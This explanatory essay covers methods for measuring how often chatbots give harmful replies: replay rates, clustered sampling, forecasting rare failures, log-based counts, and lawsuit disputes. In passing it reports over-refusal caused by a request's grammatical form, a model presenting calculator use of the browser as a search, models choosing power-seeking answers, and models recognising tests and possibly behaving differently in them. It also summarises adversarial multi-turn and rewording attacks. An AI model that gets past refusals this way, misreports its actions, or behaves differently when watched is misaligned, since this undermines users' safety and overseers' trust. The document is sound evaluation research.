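In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over their 20 runs.

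Some of these changes came from the temperature, so Larsen also compared the five seeds at each temperature separately. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests changed label from one seed to another. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, although the seed should make no difference there. Larsen suspects that small differences in the hardware's arithmetic caused some of these changes, and attributes at least 9 of one model's 81 changes to the judge alone. Two judges also gave different rates for the same model, with one finding that 32% of requests changed label over the 20 runs and the other 27%.

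Requests whose label never changed aren't necessarily stable. If a harmful reply has a 3% chance on each run, 20 runs will miss it 54% of the time. Larsen's method is good at finding requests where the model's replies often vary and much weaker at finding rare failures like the man's.

The results also depend on the mix of requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The same models would have looked steadier on a set with fewer copyright requests. Fifteen requests are too few to show that small models are steady on self-harm in general, let alone larger ones.

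### Why a thousand runs can be worth 39

Angell and colleagues measured how wording affects the chance of harm, and *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that refusal rates also differ between grammatical forms of the same request. The two forms in which models most often refused harmful requests were also the two in which they most often refused harmless ones (25% and 30% of the time), so some of the apparent caution was a reaction to the form.

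*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that a single word can affect whether a small open model refuses. But when rewording reduced refusals of harmful requests, an automatic grader's harmfulness score rose by at most 0.04. Wording can therefore appear to have a larger effect when testers count refusals than when they count harmful replies.

Because wording matters, replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and a tester who treats them all as independent will be overconfident. Suppose someone samples 20 paraphrases of the man's last message 50 times each. The number of independent trials that these replies are worth is approximately

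n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of replies, m is the number per prompt, and r is the within-prompt correlation, which is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. If every paraphrase has the same replay rate, r is 0 and each reply counts in full. If each paraphrase either always fails or never does, r is 1, and the 1,000 replies are worth only 20. With r = 0.5, they are worth

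1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 25.5 ≈ 39

If a fifth of the replies were hostile, a tester who counted 1,000 independent trials would report a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but with 39 trials it would be about 12.5 points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

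Running each paraphrase more often hardly helps, because 20 paraphrases with r = 0.5 can never give as much information as more than 20/0.5, or 40, independent trials, however large m gets. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for models that rate an item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were only as informative as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A tester who wants to know about paraphrases in general would learn far more from a thousand paraphrases run once each than from 20 run 50 times each.

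The correlation can be lower in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a method for calculating the margin of error from grouped scores without assuming a value for r.

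The correction is necessary when someone uses runs on a few wordings to estimate the rate for a larger class of wordings. It doesn't apply to exact replay. Four hundred runs of the man's full input count as 400 trials because the class contains only that input.

When a harm is rare, a tester can miss it entirely even if the correlation is low. In the earlier example, one paraphrase in ten has a replay rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. The correlation is only about 0.09, yet a tester who picks 20 wordings from a large class with that mix has a 12% chance of picking no dangerous ones. A tester who picked none would never see a hostile reply, however many times they ran each prompt.

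### What happens in longer conversations

The man got his hostile reply after about sixty messages, while many safety tests stop after one. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three open models for about a hundred messages. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request, and an automatic classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The figures below are the ranges over the three models and two requests:

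| Position in the conversation | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85% to 100% |
| Sixth reply | 38% to 61% |
| Fifty-first reply | 15% to 44% |

For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis had the software write two versions of every message and continue from both, which gave 2,048 complete paths. They repeated this with ten seeds. In the longer test, they followed 2,500 conversations for each model and request. All of these conversations began from one of two requests, so they provide little evidence about how fast safety would decline for a third request.

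Replies kept getting less safe even during stretches when the simulated user's messages were getting safer. This suggests that the earlier conversation affects the reply, as the man's history did in the invented example. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this inference because the classifier may have rated messages as safe when they pursued the harmful request indirectly.

The man wasn't pursuing a harmful request, so these rates describe a different class of conversations from his. Tests with vulnerable users are closer to his case. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that when such users were simulated with nine chatbots, risk usually built up over several turns. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safety is harder to maintain over a long conversation.

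To isolate the effect of a single message, Mock and colleagues copied conversations at the point where a chatbot set a limit or suggested outside help, then continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager. Without hidden instructions, chatbots were 11.8 percentage points more likely to fail on mental health diagnosis if the teenager pushed back against a limit than if the teenager accepted it. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without hidden instructions, but by only 1.6 points with hidden safety instructions. A tester who left out the safety instructions would therefore overestimate how much declining help affects a chatbot that has them.

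The headline figure of 43.3% also depends on the denominator. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed that criterion in any of the scenario's branches. The failure rates without instructions were 19.9% in conversations where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it, or about half the headline figure. The counting rule may not explain the whole difference, since these two rates leave out conversations in which the chatbot never offered help. But a parent who read that chatbots fail 43.3% of the time would probably think this described single conversations, rather than the worst result from several versions of each one.

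### Researchers posing as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 and published the results that year in *Fake Friend*. Researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds, with personas built around self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. They worked through 20 prepared prompts with each account in conversations of up to two hours. They also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to OpenAI's developer interface, at temperature 1. They read all 1,200 answers and labelled 638 (53%) as harmful.

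CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a summary for the public, says that the group repeated each test 20 times. The researchers repeated the prompts, not the three long conversations. The 53% is the share of harmful answers to 60 equally weighted prompts that researchers wrote and sent through the developer interface. It doesn't measure how often answers were harmful in the long conversations, or how often they are when real teenagers talk to ChatGPT.

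Only 36 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer in the developer interface. Those 36 prompts produced 720 answers, of which 638, or 89%, were harmful, while the other 24 prompts produced no harmful answers. The 53% is therefore mostly an average of prompts that nearly always drew harmful answers and prompts that never did. More prompts of either kind would have moved the overall figure towards 89% or towards zero without any change in ChatGPT. CCDH states in one heading that ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 53% of prompts, but that figure is the share of answers that were harmful, and the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer is 60%.

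Correcting for clustering widens the margin of error for prompts of this kind in general from 3 percentage points to at least 11. Even if all 36 prompts had the same 89% rate, the within-prompt correlation would be about 0.76, and the 1,200 answers would give as much information as about 78 independent ones. If the rates differed, the equivalent number would be lower, down to a minimum of 60. The wider margin also assumes that the 60 prompts are like a random sample of some larger set, although the researchers chose them to reflect particular risks.

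The researchers used a broad outcome criterion: they counted any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and recorded separately whether it included a warning. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings before giving detailed plans, according to PBS. Excluding answers with warnings would have lowered the rate, but would be hard to defend if the plan that followed was dangerous.

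In the long conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 in the developer interface, even though each prompt was sent 20 times there. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions or other settings may have made the chat version more compliant. But the conversations also included earlier messages, and researchers could follow up when ChatGPT refused, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

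OpenAI later made the opposite complaint about the developer interface. In a second CCDH test, GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 63 of 120 cases and GPT-4o in 52 of 120, the news site Futurism reports. OpenAI replied that the test had used the developer interface, which lacks some of the chatbot's protections, and did not reflect improvements made in early October. Both objections could be right, since a product's additional instructions and filters can raise the rate of harmful answers on some prompts and lower it on others. The test is also weak evidence that the two models differ. If the 120 answers from each were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

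The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), by the Canadian research group Media Ecosystem Observatory, tested the developer and consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude separately. It could test Meta AI only as a consumer product. The rate of harmful answers ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer system. Those two systems may come from different companies, so the range doesn't show how much the interface alone matters, but it does make it risky to use a result from the developer interface as an estimate for the chat product.

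### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

Even a test with 100,000 runs is tiny compared with a popular chatbot's traffic. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the most dangerous queries in a large deployment from a much smaller test, even when nothing had gone wrong in the test.

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability of each query, which is its replay rate for a chosen behaviour. Two queries may both produce a harmless answer, yet one may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one and the other 1 in a billion. The highest of these probabilities grow as a tester tries more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that the growth often follows a regular pattern.

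They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record floods and other maxima, suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues find the constants a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

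An invented example shows how fast the forecast can rise. Suppose that in a test one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the points lie on the straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

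| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts.

From this line, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries and the share of queries above a chosen threshold. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once:

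1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to fail. With 10,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, it is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They compared forecasts made from small samples of these queries with the results for larger samples. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

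| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were that close. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

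Most of these forecasts used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, but Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to an ordinary replay. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries, sampled at least 100 answers to each and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

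In another experiment, which did not involve hostile users, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of hidden instructions for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical advice. They measured how often the model chose actions such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. This is encouraging for predicting accidental failures, although answering a multiple-choice question is very different from replying in a two-hour conversation.

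All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. The assumption held in the experiments because the same process generated both sets. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when it fails, and they note that attackers can adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. They also did not test deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test.

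The forecast could easily miss the danger in the man's case. According to the earlier figures, 1 in 60,000 conversations reaches a point as bad as his did. A random test of 1,000 conversations would have a 1.7% chance of including one, while a day with 10 million conversations would include about 167. Even if the test conversations came from the same traffic, the ten highest scores would almost certainly belong to other kinds of conversations, so the line through them would carry no information about his.

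Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this can make forecasts far too low. They also tried the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, estimating the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, they randomly divided 2,300 prompts into 250 for the test and 2,050 for the simulated deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They picked this example to illustrate a large error, but because the division was random, it shows that the highest scores have to continue along the same line even when both sets come from the same source.

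Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to retrain the model so that the line better predicts its worst failures. On the toxic prompts, retraining one small model typically cut the forecast's squared error by more than two-thirds. Only people who can retrain the model can use this method. Developers can also draw test queries from past use, as Jones and colleagues suggest, whereas outsiders who write their own prompts have to guess what real users send.

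## What counts taken from real conversations show

A company that holds its chatbot's logs can sample conversations at random from its traffic instead of guessing what people send. Each kind of conversation then appears in the sample about as often as it does in use, so the sample is already weighted by use. The share of bad replies in it estimates the class rate directly, without any need to measure replay rates.

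However, the logs contain only one reply to each full input. If ten people had each reached a point where a hostile reply had a 3% chance, the logs would show ten patient replies about three times in four, and the count would then be the same as for ten safe conversations. The logs also don't record what people did after they closed the window.

### Counting people in distress

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both figures describe the state of users rather than the number of bad replies from ChatGPT.

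Çelebi (2025) reports in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. To compare users with messages, suppose that each user sent 20 messages (an invented figure) a week.

| Unit | Showing signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
|---|---|
| Messages | 1 in 2,000 |
| Users active in a week | 1 in 667 |
| People in a week | 1.2 million |
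| Messages in a week, at 20 per user | 8 million |
| People in a year | 1.2 million to 62 million |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a person for the whole week. If someone writes once about suicide and 19 times about recipes, the 19 recipe messages lower the share of messages. Only the estimate for messages includes implicit signs, so dividing 8 million messages by 1.2 million people doesn't give the number of such messages per person in distress.

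The range in the last row is wide because a weekly figure doesn't show how many people are counted in more than one week. If the same 1.2 million people were in distress every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be 62 million, or nearly 8% of a user base that stayed at 800 million. A headline about "0.15% of users" is hard to interpret without the word "weekly".

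### How well ChatGPT replied to them

In a separate test of reply quality, OpenAI ran the updated GPT-5 and the August 2025 version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automatic grader checked whether the replies met the company's standard. On suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met it, compared with 77% of the old model's. The table shows these scores as failure rates and compares the improvement with the one OpenAI estimated in real traffic.

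| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Failures on difficult conversations | Fall in the test | Fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations behind the 9% error rate because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic. Applying that rate to 1.2 million suicidal people a week gives 108,000 who get a bad reply, but this isn't a reliable estimate. It could be too high, since ordinary conversations with people in distress are probably easier, or too low, since a person who sends several such messages gives the model several chances to fail.

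OpenAI reports how much the rate of bad replies in its traffic fell after the update, but not the rate before or after, so the falls don't show how common bad replies are. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. With 8 million messages a week, the first would leave 280,000 bad replies and the second 2,800.

The improvement on the test can also mislead. Suppose testers pick an input because the old model failed on it, but it fails in only half of replays. The same model would then pass half the time when run again and appear to have improved. Whether this explains the larger falls for psychosis and emotional reliance depends on how OpenAI picked its examples. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

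### When most of the flags are wrong

Nobody can read billions of messages, so these counts depend on classifiers. Suppose that 0.05% of messages are truly of the kind sought, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million messages would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the kind sought | 450 | 50 | 500 |
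| Other messages | 1,000 | 998,500 | 999,500 |
| Total | 1,450 | 998,550 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,450 flags are right, or 31%. A company that published the share of flagged messages would report 0.145%, almost three times the true rate. It can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier errs:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives back 0.05%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the company estimated that rate from 10,000 harmless messages, it would expect about ten false alarms, and ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A false alarm rate of 0.05% would roughly double the corrected figure to 0.11%, and a rate of 0.145% would reduce it to zero.

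Reading the flagged messages works better. If reviewers checked 1,000 of them and found 310 correct, they would know the share of correct flags to within about 3 percentage points. Finding the messages the classifier misses is much harder, because the 50 missed messages are spread among nearly a million unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to expect to find one.

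False alarms are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting messages. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a week would have about a 2% chance of at least one false flag, 13 times OpenAI's 0.15%. A count of users therefore needs a far stricter classifier than this one, or a second check. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Its post doesn't give the error rates needed to correct the figures.

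### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one severe pattern, Claude agreed with users who believed there were elaborate plots against them.

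A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the subject, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale.

| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
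| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, software development | Under 1% |

The 8% is about a hundred times the 0.076%, partly because of the topic and partly because the 8% also includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of potential. The comparison with software is fairer because both rates count the same outcomes. Software makes up about 40% of Claude's conversations, so it lowers the overall rate much as recipes do in the invented example.

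Press reports can repeat a study's figure but misstate what it counts. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported "signs of reality distortion" in 1 in 1,300 chats. That is the rate for conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, even though the researchers also looked for them in conversations with moderate potential.

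To check the ratings, people labelled 50 conversations on the study's seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is accurate enough to find broad patterns, but it can't support a figure as small as 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5% of the screened conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate of 0.5%, because even if Opus made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

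The screening step errs in the other direction, by discarding some serious cases. In a check on 5,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down, it discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale. It kept 22% of the conversations in that check but only 7% of ordinary traffic, so the two mixes clearly differ, and the share of serious cases it misses may differ too.

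Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. They saw each conversation on its own, so if someone sent a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it the next day and never told Claude, the study would not have counted the regret.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that looked for this harm only in complaints would miss much of it.

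### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Counts from conversation logs describe models that people are already using. To forecast how a new model will behave, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old ChatGPT conversations through it. They picked random points in past conversations, kept everything up to the user's message, and had the new model write the next reply, which an automatic grader then labelled. Each kind of request therefore counts in the forecast roughly in proportion to how often past users made it.

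The procedure resembles an exact replay of the man's conversation, but it runs a very large number of inputs once each instead of one input 400 times. It also avoids the problem that models can often recognise designed tests and may behave differently in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

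OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would produce 20 kinds of bad output. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results. They also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

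Replay was better than OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the 13 changes of at least 1.5 times that both methods could forecast, replay got the direction right in 12 and the usual test in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates barely changed between models, so assuming no change was often nearly right. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, so it may be most useful when something has gone wrong with a new model.

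Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that changes in what users send mattered less.

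Rates also varied while a single model was in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the hidden instructions may explain some of it. A rate for "GPT-5.2" therefore also depends on when it was measured.

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The invented product-wide rate of 1 in 2 million conversations, or 1 in 20 million replies, is a hundred times rarer than that. A million random replays would produce 0.05 hostile replies on average, so the developer would almost certainly see none.

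Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If all million replays came from conversations about losing a job, where the rate is 1 in 50,000 replies, the developer would expect 20 hostile ones. Multiplying that rate by the topic's 0.25% share of traffic gives 1 in 20 million again. This method works only if someone already suspects the topic, and the calculation here also assumes that there are no hostile replies in other conversations.

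The replayed ChatGPT conversations leave out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something painful to discuss may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission. If the missing conversations were 5% of the total but contained 30% of the hostile replies, the rate in the rest would be about a quarter lower than the true rate.

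### Who holds the logs and chooses the categories

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) concede that the most informative evidence often depends on data that only the developers have. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations.

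That is a surprisingly good result for old data, but it applies to common failures in short chats. For failures related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so few would be like the man's. He might also have written less about his family if he had known strangers would read it.

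Developers also decide what to count, and a company that can choose the outcome criterion, the denominator and the date of publication can look safe without falsifying anything. OpenAI published the share of users in distress and the percentage by which bad replies fell, but not the share of replies that were bad. None of its three areas covers hostility towards the user. Using Anthropic's scales, a rater might count the reply the man received as confirming a false belief about himself, but another rater could reasonably disagree.

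The privacy argument against opening the logs is strong, especially for conversations about suicide. Removing names may not be enough, because sixty messages about a man's job and family could still identify him. Even publishing counts becomes riskier as the reference class narrows, so the classes most informative about someone in his position are also the hardest to publish safely. A count over all conversations exposes nobody, but a count of two-hour conversations with people who had just lost their jobs at one factory might describe a single person.

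Courts can order disclosure, as the New York court did with 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but this is a poor way for researchers to get data routinely. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes a more guarded approach in a bereaved family's lawsuit. The company said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal.

Outsiders can also choose the questions while the company keeps the conversations. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude through Anthropic's internal analysis tool, with a privacy audit of the data it shared. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions and rating scales, so another company could apply the same criteria to its own traffic. Neither step lets an outsider confirm that the sample was complete or that the classifier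 worked as described.

An independent auditor could check both, and European law may soon provide one. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The resulting duties include yearly independent audits and data access for approved researchers who study certain risks, according to Search Engine Journal. The law firm Slaughter and May says the compliance deadline is in January 2027. It is still unclear how far this access will extend to private conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

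OpenAI could publish the failure rate behind its 65% improvement, the number of messages it checked and its classifier's error rates without revealing what any user wrote. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold these figures, though it is a good reason not to publish transcripts.

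## How published chatbot incidents have been classified

People outside chatbot companies mostly learn about harmful replies from lawsuits and news reports, which describe one user at a time and seldom give figures for other users. The two sides in a dispute still compare the replies with something, and whatever they choose serves as a reference class even if nobody states a rate.

### Two ways to count one teenager's conversations

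Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI replied in November that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025).

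The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, give their own counts of mentions and flagged messages in the *First Amended Complaint*. Fortune (2025) reported the same totals when the family first sued.

| What was counted | Number | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm | 377 | Parents |
| Of those, flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 | Parents |
| Of those, flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 | Parents |
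| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 | Parents |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 | Parents |
| Times ChatGPT directed him to help | More than 100 | OpenAI |

All of these counts come from one user's history, and none is a count of harmful replies. The flags show how often the conversation contained signs of danger. The 1,275 mentions probably include some of OpenAI's referrals, because replies that named a suicide hotline could be counted as mentions.

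The number of flags also depends on the confidence cut-off. If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, between about 100 and 263 of the 377 messages would actually have contained self-harm content, and even 100 is a large number for one teenager.

The complaint's figures show how dividing by total use can hide a danger. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Over roughly the same period, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300. If "a few dozen" means about 36, about one message was flagged per 100 chats at both times. Tracking only this rate would have shown almost no change while the number of flagged messages grew about eightfold.

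Classifying the referrals as good replies is also debatable. Edelson PC describes replies in which ChatGPT suggested that Adam seek help and then continued the conversation. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Robbie Torney of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that mentioning a hotline while continuing to talk doesn't interrupt a harmful exchange. The parents may therefore be counting some replies as failures while OpenAI counts the same replies as safeguards that worked.

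Each side also chooses how much of Adam's history to consider. OpenAI said the original complaint used selective portions of his chats, and pointed to risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to, and emphasised what it wrote on the final night. The wider history is relevant to what caused the death, but good replies in earlier weeks don't make a dangerous reply on the last night less dangerous.

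OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A class limited to permitted use would leave out the conversations in which people are most at risk. In Getty's case, Smith counted prompts that the developer had advised against, because she thought people would send them anyway. By the same reasoning, the class should include conversations that break OpenAI's terms.

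To estimate a propensity from this history, someone would have to choose the points at which Adam disclosed that he was in danger and measure the replay rate at each. Even then, the replay rates would leave out part of what ChatGPT did, because its earlier replies affected what he wrote next. His parents allege that ChatGPT once resisted a request, then answered after he gave a different reason, which ChatGPT itself had suggested. A replay that starts after the suggestion treats it as part of the input.

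The inputs for such a test may become easier to get. In December 2025 OpenAI said the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts under seal, and that the court would decide what to make public. The lawsuit is one of 12 that a San Francisco court has grouped, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The 12 cases were still in dispute in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

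### A refusal first and advice later

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. A year later his mother and stepfather sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT refused at first and gave information about drugs only after more prompts. The parents also say that ChatGPT refused at first. But they allege that it began giving advice after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*.

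OpenAI's account points to a change in the input, and the parents' account points to a change in the model. Replays could separate the two explanations, but only if someone filled in the two unknown results:

| | Earlier model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| His first question, in a new chat | Refusal, according to the parents | Unknown |
| His later questions, with history and memory | Unknown | Advice, according to the parents |

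If GPT-4o also refused the first question nearly every time, the earlier messages would explain much of the change. If the earlier model gave the same advice after the same history, the new version would explain little. The messages and the new version could also both have contributed. A faithful test would need to include the chatbot's stored memory, since Nelson's parents allege that it saved details of his drug use and used them to personalise its advice.

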